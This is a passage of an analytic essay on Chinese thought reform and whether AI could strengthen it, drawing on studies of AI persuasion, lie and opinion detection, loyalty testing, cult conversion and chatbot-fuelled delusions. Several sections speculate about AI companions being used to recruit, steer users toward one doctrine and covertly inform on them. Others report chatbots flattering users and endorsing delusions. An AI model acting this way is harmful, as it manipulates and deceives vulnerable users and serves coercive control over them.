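The gains from repetition would be larger if people resisted a machine less than they resisted a cadre. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against whatever the person had said first, but some people believed they were talking to another participant and others believed they were talking to an AI. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

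When a friend disagrees with us, we usually want to win him over, and we defend our own view in the process. Tomaino found that people had less desire to persuade an AI because they saw little point in arguing with it. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, and many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that someone had programmed its position in advance.

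AI could remove one source of resistance to thought reform. A prisoner in a struggle session argued with eight men, and losing to them was humiliating. An AI doesn't gain status by winning, and conceding a point to it in private may be less embarrassing. If people rehearse fewer objections, they may have fewer ready for the next conversation.

However, people can argue less with an AI and still feel just as pressed. Tomaino's participants gave up on persuading the AI, and they had little at stake in whether they came to prefer morning exercise. A prisoner whose release depends on his answers would still know that the prison had put the AI in his cell, and he could resent the prison for it. Study groups also relied on people voicing their doubts, and someone who doesn't bother to object to an AI gives it fewer doubts to answer.

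People have long worried that opinions accepted without much thought don't last. Hackenburg and colleagues considered this because their AI's long, rapid messages may have left people little chance to think of objections. If so, its effects might have faded faster than those of human persuaders, but they didn't find that. The comparison is imprecise because so little of the human effect was left to measure. Still, it doesn't support the idea that changes of opinion produced by AI are especially fragile.

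None of these experiments kept up the pressure long enough, or on a subject that mattered enough, to produce the resentment Lifton described. That resentment was also very hard to see while the pressure lasted. In early 1957 the students at Peking University were attending their classes and nearly all belonged to the Youth Corps, but a few months later they were covering a wall with attacks on the Party.

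## Telling sincere change from performance

The Party had asked these students for their opinions almost every day, but honest answers were dangerous. Graduation, promotion and release from prison all depended on showing the right outlook, so people who hadn't changed had as much reason to show it as people who had. By his third year in prison Vincent could confess convincingly, but his judge still couldn't know whether he believed his own confession.

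Suppose that 20 of 100 prisoners have sincerely converted, and that all 20 say so. If 72 of the other 80 say the same in order to get out, then 92 prisoners profess conversion and only 22 per cent of them mean it. Officials learn almost nothing when a prisoner professes conversion, because there was already a 20 per cent chance that he was a convert before he spoke. They learn more when a prisoner refuses, because all eight who refuse are certainly unconverted.

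Zhou Enlai's survey of 141 teachers has the same weakness. The share rated "progressive" rose from 18 to 41 per cent in six years, an increase of about 32 teachers. They may have come to agree with the Party, or they may have learned in study groups how a progressive teacher talks. Assessors could judge a person's outlook only by what he said and did, and by 1956 people knew what they were expected to say. The same problem affects Zhou's figures for intellectuals in general, which Lifton reports as 40 per cent progressive, 40 per cent in the middle, a little over 10 per cent backward and a few per cent counter-revolutionary.

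### How a whole group can profess a view that few hold

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) used the term preference falsification for publicly stating, under social or political pressure, a view one doesn't hold. He defined a person's private preference as the position he would take in a secret ballot. In his model, people deciding what to say weigh the reward or punishment for being known to hold a view and the discomfort of saying something they don't believe. The reward or punishment depends on how many others openly hold the view, and the discomfort grows with the distance between their public and private positions. People ignore the effect on the government, because one voice won't change it.

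Suppose all ten people in a study group say they support collective farms, but only two would say so in a secret ballot. The other eight would each criticise the farms if enough others already had. Two of them need one other critic, a third needs two, a fourth needs three, and so on up to the eighth, who needs seven. Nobody is willing to criticise first, so the cadre records all ten as supporters.

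Suppose something gets one of the two boldest members to speak. The other joins in, two critics are enough for the third, and soon all eight are criticising the farms. If the third had needed three others instead of two, the criticism would have stopped at two people, even though all eight would still have disliked the farms. So neither the original unanimity nor the final number of critics reliably measures what the group thinks.

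Members of such a group mislead one another as well as the cadre, and Kuran argued that the people of a whole country can do the same. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, sixteen months before his monarchy fell. As late as the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini privately doubted that the revolution he led would succeed.

### What the Hundred Flowers revealed

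When the Party invited criticism in the Hundred Flowers campaign, some of the harshest criticism came from people it counted as its own. One Party member compared intellectuals to a slave girl who must win her mistress's favour and whose inner life consists of "only submission and flattery". Li, one of the two students Lifton interviewed, said that many of the first to protest at Peking University were Party members and Youth Corps leaders. A survey taken a few months earlier would presumably have classed them as progressive.

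The outburst proved that people had been concealing a great deal, but they were still speaking in public, and Lifton says there is no way of knowing what percentage of intellectuals agreed with the critics. As in the study group, people who disliked the Party only a little may have joined in once many others had. Some may even have exaggerated their complaints because, for a few weeks, the Party was demanding criticism.

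The Party began its counter-attack six weeks into the campaign, with an editorial in the *People's Daily* headed "What is This For?" Li noticed that many of the most vehement critics now denounced "rightists" the loudest. He estimated that about a third of the students fully agreed with the crackdown, while the rest were bitter, torn or merely compliant. Lifton suspected that even some of the frightened people who recanted really did repent. So the students' statements were hard to interpret, whether they attacked or defended the Party.

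Party leaders later hinted that they had planned the campaign to expose "poisonous weeds". Lifton didn't believe this, because the strength of the criticism seems to have surprised them. But if the campaign was a test of loyalty, the Party could hardly repeat it, since intellectuals now knew what happened to people who spoke honestly.

### How well software detects lies

AI would solve the measurement problem if it could tell a sincere statement from an insincere one. Researchers have tried for decades to build software that does this from text. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 models and estimated their average accuracy at 74.4 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Older methods, in which people code statements by hand, reach about 70 per cent. Large language models did slightly worse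 than simple statistical models, although researchers had mostly used the language models without training them for the task.

Accuracy in a prison would probably be lower than even 74 per cent. Only about a quarter of the models were tested on data from a different source than their training data, and such testing lowered accuracy by nearly 5 percentage points. Earlier studies found that accuracy could fall to chance when the kind of lie changed, for example from false opinions to false intentions. About two-fifths of the research reports concerned fake reviews, and inventing a hotel review is very different from pretending for three years to have changed one's politics.

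*Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) reports worse results from four language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models judged 700 statements, among them true and false opinions about friends, courtroom testimony and students' denials that they had cheated in a quiz. They were right 54.6 per cent of the time, about as often as people usually are. Giving the models a theory of how liars behave mostly changed how often they judged statements honest. That share ranged from 32 to 88 per cent depending on the theory, but accuracy stayed between 51 and 59 per cent.

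Suppose 1,000 people profess conversion and 200 are sincere. The table shows what would happen if a prison released everyone the software classified as sincere, assuming the software was equally accurate with converts and pretenders.

| Accuracy | Converts released | Pretenders released | Share of those released who are sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.6% (language models) | 109 | 363 | 23% |
| 74.4% (average in the research) | 149 | 205 | 42% |
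| 95% (hypothetical) | 190 | 40 | 83% |

At the average accuracy, most of those released would be pretending, and the prison would keep 51 people who had sincerely changed, as it asked. A stricter setting would release fewer pretenders but keep more converts. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that errors of this kind teach people that compliance won't keep them safe. Their main concern is the search for dissidents, who are so rare that even very accurate software flags mostly innocent people. In thought reform, sincere converts may be the rare group. If only 40 of the 1,000 were sincere, about the rate Lifton found among the Westerners he studied, software with 74.4 per cent accuracy would release roughly eight pretenders for every convert.

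Professions of belief may be especially hard to judge. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports that a language model often classified statements of opinion as truthful simply because they expressed a personal conviction. A thought summary consists largely of such statements. Pretenders could also use AI. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) showed that a language model can reword lies so that a lie detector classifies them as true.

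These tests judged short texts, whereas a prison could give its software months of conversation with the same person. That might help a great deal, because a pretender has to remember what he has said and keep up the pretense when he is tired or angry. But Vincent's interrogators also checked for inconsistencies, and he learned to avoid inconsistent answers.

### Inferring opinions from ordinary talk

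Software may judge sincerity better by ignoring what people say about the Party and looking at what they say about everything else. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o posts by American Republicans and Democrats and asked which party each writer favoured. On their scale, guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect answers score 1. Using only posts on non-political topics, the model scored 0.69 for users of a debating site and 0.80 for users of Reddit, compared with 0.75 and 0.83 on political topics. Posts about religion or science revealed more than posts about sport or music, and combining many posts by the same person worked better than judging each post separately.

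This threatens a pretender more than lie detection does, because he would have to guard even remarks that seem unrelated to politics. But the people in the study weren't hiding anything, and the Reddit users were active partisans whose comments other partisans had liked. The method also relies on tastes and turns of phrase that tend to go with a political view. A landlord's son who had sincerely become a Communist might keep the vocabulary he grew up with, and the software could misclassify him as a pretender.

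A government could also compare people's public statements with their private messages. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), the Hong Kong activist and former legislator Law describes someone who sent a colleague a joke about Xi Jinping and immortality on the messaging app WeChat. The message vanished from the sender's phone and never reached the colleague. This shows that software can read private messages in China, and why people might stop putting their real opinions in them.

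As people become more careful, the software has less to learn from. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), he tested it using ten million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo and a real company's model for scoring political sensitivity, and found that self-censorship and preference falsification could cripple such systems. Law writes that training on posts from freer countries helps only partly, because Chinese users have their own puns and coded phrases, and censors still need people to judge ambiguous cases. These findings concern censorship, which needs to recognise forbidden ideas. A false convert is probably harder to detect, because he expresses only approved ones.

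### The Hefei loyalty test

According to news reports in the summer of 2022, the Hefei Comprehensive National Science Center in China said it had built a machine to measure loyalty to the Communist Party. The institute made the claim in a short video, which it posted on Weibo for the Party's anniversary on 1 July and later deleted. According to Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers develop device they say can test loyalty*, the video showed a researcher sitting at a screen, taking a test and receiving a score. The equipment combined readings of facial expressions, brain waves and skin conductivity. Asia Financial's *China Taps AI to Gauge 'Loyalty' of Party Members*, citing The Times, adds that the institute had monitored 43 Party members on its own research team.

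According to the institute's summary, the equipment could assess people's concentration on political education and their "recognition and mastery" of it. The summary also mentioned measuring how far they felt grateful to the Party and followed its lead. Attention is much easier to measure than gratitude. In 2018 a school in Hangzhou installed a camera system that tracked pupils' expressions and alerted the teacher when someone looked sleepy or distracted. But attentive people aren't necessarily loyal. Hu would have scored very well on concentration, yet his reading of Lenin helped turn him against Communism.

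The Hefei reports are good evidence that somebody in China wanted to measure political conviction, but they offer almost no evidence that it could be done. Radio Free Asia's report gives no accuracy figure, and it is hard to see how the institute could have produced a meaningful one. To test a loyalty detector, researchers need some people they know to be disloyal, and a Party member who admitted to disloyalty would be in serious trouble. They could ask volunteers to act disloyal, but that would only test whether the detector recognizes acting. Markowitz and Levine describe the record of lie detection by polygraph, facial expression and brain scan as often "mixed or middling".

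### Better actors or better methods

One view is that monitoring of this kind would improve compliance and teach people to perform more convincingly. Anastasopoulos and Lian make a version of this argument using Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People learn which signals the authorities watch and change those signals. The evidence for this is strong. Chinese internet users invent code words, captured Chinese soldiers told their American interviewers that they had conformed while keeping their own loyalties, and Lifton's adapters imitated zealous converts.

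Better monitoring would not necessarily reduce the number of real converts. Someone who has to sound sincere all day might come to believe some of what he says, or he might become more aware of the difference between his words and his thoughts. No experiment has compared conversion under close monitoring with conversion under little monitoring, so this step of the argument is guesswork.

The case for the other side starts with how little feedback the Party had. It couldn't tell which lectures convinced people and which only bored them, so it kept using both. The Hefei institute said it aimed to give the organisers of political education "real data" so they could improve their methods. Feedback did help the small model in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 trials, but those participants were British volunteers who had no reason to lie about their opinions.

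To show which of two courses worked better, the software wouldn't have to be right about each person, provided its error rates were the same for both groups. Suppose one course converts 30 per cent of its students and another converts 20 per cent. Software with 74.4 per cent accuracy would judge the share of sincere students to be about 5 percentage points higher in the first group, and a government could detect that difference reliably with around 1,600 students on each course. At 54.6 per cent accuracy it would need about 46,000 on each, which a large country could still manage.

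That condition is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose a course converts 200 of 1,000 students, and the software correctly classifies three-quarters of the converts and three-quarters of the pretenders. It classifies 350 students as sincere. A second course of the same size converts only 100, but gives the others so much practice at sounding converted that half of them pass as sincere. The software now classifies 525 students as sincere. A government that trusted these results would drop the course that converted more students and keep the one that taught more of them to pretend convincingly. To avoid this, it would need an independent check on what people believed, but it wanted the software because it had no such check.

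A government could get some of this information without AI. In a list experiment, researchers show half of a group three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I would leave the country if I could." People report only how many statements they agree with. If the average is 1.5 in the first half and 1.8 in the second, about 30 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has revealed their own view. This works only if people trust the arrangement, and they have less reason to trust it when they know software is studying everything else they say.

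AI might also give leaders information that their own officials would hide. A cadre who reported that his students were unmoved was reporting his own failure, and software that sent transcripts straight to Beijing would bypass him. But local officials can interfere with software too. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that during a 2022 banking scandal in Henan province, officials reportedly turned depositors' Covid health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest.

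Accurate feedback would help only if the leaders were willing to act on it, and in 1957 they responded to detailed public criticism of thought reform by prescribing more thought reform. The *People's Daily* also announced that Peking University's graduates would undergo a "political examination" of their attitudes and behaviour during the crackdown, and that the results would be kept on file and help decide their jobs.

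## Personal bonds and group membership

Studies of converts suggest that people often become attached to a movement's members before they accept its doctrine. A sociologist of religion might therefore have asked Peking University's graduates about their friends, while the examiners there wanted to know what they believed. If the studies are right, better arguments would have done little for thought reform unless they came from someone the prisoner or student cared about.

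### Friends before doctrine

In *Becoming a World-Saver*, Lofland and Stark (1965) described a small religious group they observed on the American West Coast from early 1962 to mid-1963. They disguised its name, but it was the first American branch of the Unification Church, whose members later became known to outsiders as Moonies. Members believed that God would restore the world to the conditions of Eden by 1967. Most of them lived together, pooled their wages and spent their spare time looking for recruits.

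By mid-1963 the group had 21 converts, and Lofland and Stark had full information on 15 of them. All 15 had long suffered from some acute frustration, such as a failed career or an unhappy marriage. They thought about their problems in religious terms, had found the ordinary churches inadequate and were looking for something else. They met the group at a turning point, often just after leaving college or moving to a new town. They then formed a close bond with at least one member, and had few close ties to outsiders who might have talked them out of it. These six conditions were enough for someone to profess belief. People devoted their lives to the group only if they also saw its members every day.

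Converts usually became attached to members of the group before they accepted its beliefs. Lester, a graduate student and the most intellectual of the converts, had already turned his life over to the group's leader, Miss Lee, when he told an observer that he hadn't entirely reconciled her doctrine with his intellect. Lofland and Stark wrote that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends." The first members joined through a chain of friendships. A housewife called Bertha met Miss Lee, and Bertha's two closest neighbours followed, then one neighbour's husband, then his workmate.

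Outside ties could stop the process. A newly married student grew close to Lester and Miss Lee, but the meetings embarrassed his wife. One night he rushed in crying and said he was leaving, though he still thought the message was probably true. He took months to stop believing it, as did some of Schein's grafted converts.

Bertha and her friends professed belief for many months without doing much to act on it. They began giving the group their time and money only after Miss Lee moved in with two of them, a few dozen yards from the others. Another woman resisted moving into the communal house for about eleven months. Within two months of moving in, she went from lukewarm belief to total dedication, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary.

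Lofland and Stark built their model from the same 15 people it explains, so it was bound to fit them. Rudy (1984) checked it against ten case studies of conversion in different groups. Several of the conditions applied only to some kinds of group, and only close bonds and intensive interaction with members seemed indispensable. But research that starts with converts can't show how many other people made friends in a group and never converted. Lofland and Stark saw quite a few romantic attachments between members and outsiders that didn't lead to conversion.

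Thought reform met some of these conditions by force. Arrest was a turning point, prison cut outside ties, and a crowded cell provided constant contact. Friendship was harder to produce, because cellmates were ordered to shout at a newcomer for hours. Prisoners did sometimes become friends with a more reformed cellmate, but release broke that bond and restored the old ones, which may be why so many of the Westerners changed back.

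### Workshops that guests could leave

The Unification Church's residential workshops were a later test of intensive persuasion without physical confinement. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker traced what happened to about a thousand people who attended them in the London area in 1979. The guests lived with friendly, committed members and heard lectures on the church's doctrine. About 90 per cent had no further involvement. About 8 per cent joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4 per cent were still members two years later.

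That is close to the one convert among the twenty-five Westerners Lifton interviewed, but Barker's guests had been curious enough to accept an invitation, whereas Lifton's subjects had been prisoners. The Church's success rate would be far lower than 4 per cent if it included everyone approached in the street.

A church can accept such a low rate because it can let the other 96 per cent go home and invite a thousand more people. Its workshops mostly selected the receptive people, who stayed. But the Party had to reform the professors it already had, including those who would have left a workshop on the first evening.

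Prior sympathy may also explain some of the apparent conversions in the Korean camps. Anthony and Robbins (2004), in *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements*, cite a 1956 review which concluded that the prisoners who went beyond forced compliance and embraced their captors' ideas had been somewhat sympathetic to begin with. They add that most scholars of new religions, including Barker, think their own findings contradict the claim that such groups brainwash people.

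### The Japanese prisoners at Fushun

The strongest exception to thought reform's failure with foreigners is a group of Japanese soldiers and officials whom China held as war criminals. The Soviet Union handed over 969 of them in July 1950, after holding them in camps for five years, and China imprisoned them at Fushun in the north-east. China held another 140 at Taiyuan. These prisoners had stayed on after 1945 to fight for the Nationalists.

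*A Study of Making the New Relationships between War Criminals and Sufferers* (Tsubota, 2019) reports that almost all the Fushun prisoners at first refused to admit any guilt. They said they had obeyed orders in a just war, and they expected the Chinese to take revenge. Instead, according to King and Muminov's *Japan Still Has Cadres Remaining*, the guards asked at the end of each meal whether they had eaten enough, and the prisoners soon learned to say no. They had a weekly bath and a skilled barber, and they ate the vegetables and poultry they raised. One former official remembered receiving 200 cigarettes a month. After the hunger of the Soviet camps, this treatment made a great impression.

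The staff found it hard to be kind. Kim points out in *How Can Perpetrators Bear Responsibility?* that many had survived Japanese atrocities or lost relatives in them. For *The Geography of Injustice*, the historian Barak Kushner interviewed a member of the investigation team, who recalled that he and his colleagues had used the prisoners' names and proper titles because the prisoners did not think of themselves as war criminals. It took months and then years to get some of them to talk.

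The prisoners were also under a lot of pressure. They knew that China might execute them, and they had to examine their crimes from the victims' point of view, confess in detail and rewrite confessions that the staff found inadequate. Kushner (2026), in *Political captives in East Asia*, describes Kojima Takao, a lieutenant whom the staff kept criticising for writing what he thought would please them. He grew confused about what had really happened and what they wanted to hear. He finished his confession of more than a hundred pages in 1955.

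China released 1,017 of the prisoners without trial in 1956 and convicted the other 45, according to People's Daily's *Japanese captives recall life in China* (2005). It sentenced none of them to death, and the last prisoners were home by April 1964.

About a thousand of the returned men founded an association in 1957. Ishikawa and Makino, in *Miracle at Fushun*, call it unique among Japanese veterans' groups in how frankly its members discussed their crimes. For 45 years members described in public what they had done in China. They also helped send home the remains of Chinese forced labourers who had died in Japan. Kim writes that their first book sold about 200,000 copies in two months before far-right attacks forced it out of circulation.

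They gained little from this. Takahashi Tetsuro, the association's former secretary general, recalls in *Fighting for Peace After War* (Kaneko, Inokuma and Takahashi, 2008) that the police watched the returnees and that many had great difficulty marrying, because people thought eleven years in communist countries had indoctrinated them. The association split in two during China's Cultural Revolution, reunited in 1986, and dissolved in 2002 because its members were old or dead.

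Preference falsification explains this poorly, because the men faced the opposite social pressure in Japan and China had no power over them once they were home. Tsubota judges their apologies sincere. Kushner writes that most of them continued to believe they had been "reborn" in captivity, although he calls the overall record of thought reform in East Asia ambiguous.

The change also seems to have continued after their release. The psychiatrist Noda Masaaki, who began interviewing former prisoners in the late 1980s, concluded that they really came to terms with their past only after returning to normal society. One former prisoner, Kaneko Yasuji, told a citizens' tribunal in 2000 that he had not spoken fully at Fushun about the rapes he had committed, because the staff did not press prisoners on matters they had no evidence of. Decades later, when women whom the Japanese army had forced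 into sexual slavery came forward, he felt he had to speak.

### Why it lasted

Fushun differed from Vincent's prison in several ways, and any of them could explain the result. The most important may be that the main accusation at Fushun was true. When Vincent got home, he could see that remarking on the price of shoes had not made him a spy. The Japanese veterans knew that their army had massacred civilians, and whatever they learned later was likely to confirm it.

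The Fushun prisoners also adopted only part of the Party's outlook. They came to believe that the war had been a crime and that they shared the guilt, and they worked for peace and for friendship with China. But as Kushner (2022) notes in *The Real Manchurian Candidates*, they did not try to undermine the Japanese state. Other Japanese veterans reached similar views without thought reform. Kaneko Kotaro, a former army academy cadet, gave up the imperial view of history while studying at university after the war. Endo Saburo, a former general, founded a separate friendship society in 1961. Some of the Fushun prisoners might have reached similar views if they had gone straight home in 1945.

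The evidence comes mostly from men who chose to speak. In the early 1990s the association asked its members what they knew about the army's system of sexual slavery, and 42 replied. Kim puts this at 15 per cent of the membership, which implies that about 280 members remained. Many earlier members had died by then, but some had presumably stopped taking part, and their views are harder to discover.

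The same prison had much less success with Huang Wei, a Nationalist general whom the Party held until 1975. He believed he had never given up his loyalty to the Nationalist cause. When someone later asked him how long thought reform took, he answered "27 years", the length of his imprisonment.

Comparison with the Soviet camps suggests that good treatment mattered. The Soviets held some 600,000 Japanese, mainly as labour, and offered easier work, better food and early repatriation to those who joined political activist groups. King and Muminov found mixed evidence on whether the activists believed what they said, and many activists later wrote that they had joined under pressure or to get home sooner. Itagaki Tadashi, a general's son, told the Japanese parliament in 1950 that captivity had opened his eyes to democracy. He later dropped these beliefs and publicly attacked his treatment by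 the Soviets.

A case from Taiwan, where the Nationalists ran their own programme for converting communists, also combined good treatment with company. Zeng Yongxian spent just over a year in the early 1950s in a fairly relaxed detention centre, where guards and prisoners ate at the same table. He then joined the agency that had detained him and stayed until he retired in the 1990s. His career doesn't prove what he believed, because he had a salary to protect, but he worked for some forty years alongside colleagues who shared his new political position.

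The Fushun prisoners went home together, about a thousand men with the same experience, and within a year they had an organisation, whereas Vincent left China by himself. The association may have kept the men's beliefs alive, but sincere men were also the most likely to found it and accept the disadvantages of membership. We can't separate these explanations by testing what would have happened if the men had been scattered after their release.

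The Party itself understood that the company prisoners kept affected their reform. It also held Pu Yi, the last emperor, at Fushun, where the prison staff set out to reform him by breaking up the "little court" of relatives and servants who still called him "your majesty". When he became depressed, they let his wife visit, gave the couple a large cell with a double bed, and urged her to stay married to him, but she divorced him.

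### What an AI companion can supply

A language model can easily provide the constant contact that Lofland and Stark thought necessary for full commitment. Miss Lee had to move house to be available every day, and she could live with only a few people at a time. Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) write in *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* that people can feel a strong connection to a chatbot even when they know it is artificial.

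Many people already turn to chatbots for support. In a national survey of almost 11,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17, a quarter had used one for their mental health (cited in Aquilina, 2026, *Digital Echo Chambers*). Some users become so attached that Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating the attachment as a possible behavioural addiction. Their paper is a viewpoint article and does not test the idea.

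AI may weaken competing ties too. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) lists withdrawal from human contact among the less obvious harms of chatbot use. This alone would not show that chatbots cause withdrawal, because people who have already withdrawn may be more likely to talk to one. Better evidence comes from the randomised trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, whose title states its main finding. This effect is much milder than imprisonment, but it occurs in people who are free to see their friends.

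Miss Lee's converts got a home, a circle of friends and important work, and they could see other people living by the doctrine. A chatbot companion of this sort has no such life to offer, but it could introduce its users to one another. A government or movement that ran a popular companion could find the most receptive people in each town and suggest that they meet. Those people would then provide the personal bond, with the software doing the searching that once took up the Moonies' spare time.

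At Fushun, the treatment affected prisoners partly because of who gave it. A prisoner who had burned villages ate rice served by people whose families had died in such raids. A chatbot can be endlessly patient, but it has nothing to forgive because the prisoner never harmed it.

### Delusions and spiritual awakenings

The most dramatic reports of AI changing someone's outlook come from psychiatry. Pollak and colleagues describe cases in which chatbots endorsed, elaborated and sometimes suggested false beliefs, until users developed grandiose or paranoid delusions. Many came to believe that the AI was conscious or all-knowing, and some fell in love with it. The outcomes ranged from isolation to hospital admission, suicide and homicide. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes other users who report a "spiritual awakening". They don't have a recognised illness, but the experience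 can be profound and destabilising.

These changes can be very fast by the standards of thought reform, and no judge or cellmate makes users keep talking. The same article says that a minority of users drift towards questionable convictions or outright delusions over days or weeks.

Researchers have mostly found such people by looking for harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the conversations of 19 people. Some had answered a survey for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. This is a sensible way to study how delusions develop, but it can't show how common they are, because nobody knows how many users the 19 should be compared with.

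The method also misses anyone who is still convinced. A person who thinks a chatbot has revealed the truth to him has no reason to answer an appeal for victims of chatbots. The logs may therefore under-represent lasting changes, which matter most for conversion. Lifton's reliance on refugees had the same drawback.

Individual case reports show how many other causes can be involved. The 13-year-old girl in Aquilina's report had exchanged thousands of messages over three months with a chatbot whose replies suggested she had supernatural powers, but she also arrived at hospital with a fever after a week of total insomnia. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had brought on his mania. *Chatbots, delusions, and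 treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed he was receiving coded messages about a mission, and was taking medication with limited benefit, when he began spending most evenings alone with an AI.

Reviews of such cases name people prone to psychosis and socially isolated people as the most vulnerable. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (2026) adds those who tend to discount evidence against their beliefs. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues suggest in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (2026) that these vulnerabilities interact with chatbots' tendency to flatter users and make things up. Still, some patients had no recorded history of severe mental illness, and Pollak and colleagues note that many patients were older than is usual for a first psychosis. Chatbots may be affecting people who would otherwise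 have stayed well, or case reports may just be more likely to cover older patients.

There is little systematic evidence on what people believe after they stop using the chatbot. If the new beliefs fade within weeks, the chatbot was sustaining them, much as other people's company sustained Vincent's. Hospital cases are hard to interpret because a patient who loses his phone usually gets medication, sleep and his family's attention at the same time. A better test would follow people who had an awakening but no illness, and who then gave up the chatbot without treatment.

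Newer chatbots still show behaviours linked to delusional spirals. *DelusionEval* (2026) took conversations from 18 people who reported such spirals, cut the conversations off at 677 points and had newer chatbots write the next reply. Another language model then checked the replies for 16 kinds of these behaviours.

### One doctrine for many people

The Party wanted millions of people to hold the same beliefs, whereas these chatbots develop whatever ideas each user brings. One user comes to believe in a personal mission, another in supernatural powers and a third in a secret romance. Pollak and colleagues warn that belief could split into countless bubbles of one person and one AI, each with its own standards of truth. A government would find such a population very hard to lead.

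Agreement is probably a large part of a chatbot's appeal. A chatbot that promoted a doctrine would sometimes have to tell users they were wrong, and they might then like it less. The cases of delusion therefore can't be used to estimate how many people a government could convert. They show that long conversations with a chatbot can accompany a great change in some people's outlook when nobody is choosing the direction of that change.

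Yet a skilled recruiter can start from a person's own ideas and still lead him to a fixed doctrine. The Communist army started from its captives' grievances, and Miss Lee's group started from visions. Several of her converts had been hearing voices or seeing spirits for years, and according to the doctrine, these spirits had been preparing them for its message. A chatbot could do the same with each user separately, agreeing with their complaints and then giving the same explanation for all of them.

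The delusions have more in common than one would expect if each user only heard his own thoughts repeated. Belief in a conscious or all-knowing AI keeps recurring, although no leader has told people to adopt it. Users may have picked it up from films and news, or the models may tend to steer conversations toward it. If the models do, an operator could presumably make them steer toward a different belief. The experiments on conspiracy theories changed only single beliefs, and nobody has publicly tested whether an AI companion could bring many attached users to the same complete outlook over several months.

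### A companion after release

No cadre could go home with Vincent, but an AI app could have talked to him on the ship, reminded him of what he had valued in his re-education, and answered his wife's objections as they came up. It would have had a record of every conversation from his three years in prison.

Continued reinforcement from other people may help new beliefs last. When one of Miss Lee's recruits began to waver, firm believers were there to talk him through what they called an "attack of Satan". The Fushun veterans met for decades and kept their beliefs. By contrast, nobody continued the argument after the persuasion experiments, and most of their effect faded.

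The idea that AI could stop converts from changing back is plausible but has not been tested directly. The believers and the veterans were human, and the experiments never gave anyone an AI companion to take home. A trial could test the idea by changing people's views in the same way, then giving half of them a companion that kept discussing the subject and the other half one that avoided it.

The weakest point is that a released prisoner can delete the app, as Vincent might have done once he had turned against his captors. A companion could keep influencing only someone who still wanted its company, so it would probably have more effect on a person who was half persuaded than on one who had been pretending.

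Inside its own borders, a government could require people to keep the app as a condition of release or of a job. But users would soon suspect that it reported to the police, and they would tell it what they were supposed to say, as Hu's classmates did with the cadres. To keep their trust, the government would have to either stop using the app as an informer or hide that it was one. By contrast, the Fushun veterans went to their meetings voluntarily, even while the Japanese police were watching them.

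## How far adult values can be changed

The Fushun veterans came to condemn the war they had fought in, but this may not have required new values. Most presumably already thought murder was wrong, and in prison they came to call their own conduct in Chinese villages murder. The Party wanted its own citizens to change much more, by putting the revolution above their families, friends and private judgment. If few adults can change that much, human psychology will eventually limit what a government can gain from better persuaders and more time.

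### Belief, attitude and value

Take a Chinese student in 1950 whose uncle rents out land. The student's beliefs are what he thinks is true, such as that his uncle's tenants go hungry because the rent is high. His attitude to land reform is how far he favours taking land from landlords like his uncle. His values include how much he minds strangers going hungry and how much loyalty he thinks he owes his family.

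Suppose a cadre tells a man that the tenants in a village are going hungry, and his support for land reform rises from 50 to 60 on a 100-point scale. His values haven't changed. The argument worked because he already cared about hungry strangers. If he visited the village and found the tenants eating well, his support would probably drop back to 50.

Suppose the cadre gets him to put the Party above his family. He would denounce his uncle even if the uncle were a generous landlord. He might choose a different job and a different wife, and he would take the Party's side on questions nobody had discussed with him. To detect this kind of change, a researcher has to ask about many subjects the persuader never raised and find out what the person would give up for the new value. A shift of about ten points on one policy, roughly what the best AI persuaders produce, can't show that someone's values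 have changed in this way.

Hardly anybody is against loyalty or freedom, so a study of people's values has to find out which ones they would give up for others. The psychologist Milton Rokeach therefore had people rank eighteen values by importance. Shalom Schwartz, whose questionnaires are now more widely used, identified ten basic values, such as security, tradition, power and benevolence, and argued that pursuing some gets in the way of others. On either approach, changing someone's values mostly means changing their priorities.

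### How little most adults change

In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), the sociologists Kiley and Vaisey looked for lasting change in American adults' answers to 183 questions about their attitudes and behaviour. The answers came from the General Social Survey, which interviewed each person three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014.

They compared two models of how people answer the same question over time. In the first, "active updating", each answer starts from the previous one: *y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ, where *v* is the effect of whatever has happened since. If a new friend changes someone's mind in 2008, that person's 2010 answer will start from the new position. In the second, "settled dispositions", each person has a fixed baseline, *U*, and events move their answers away from it only temporarily: *y*ₜ = *U* + *v*ₜ.

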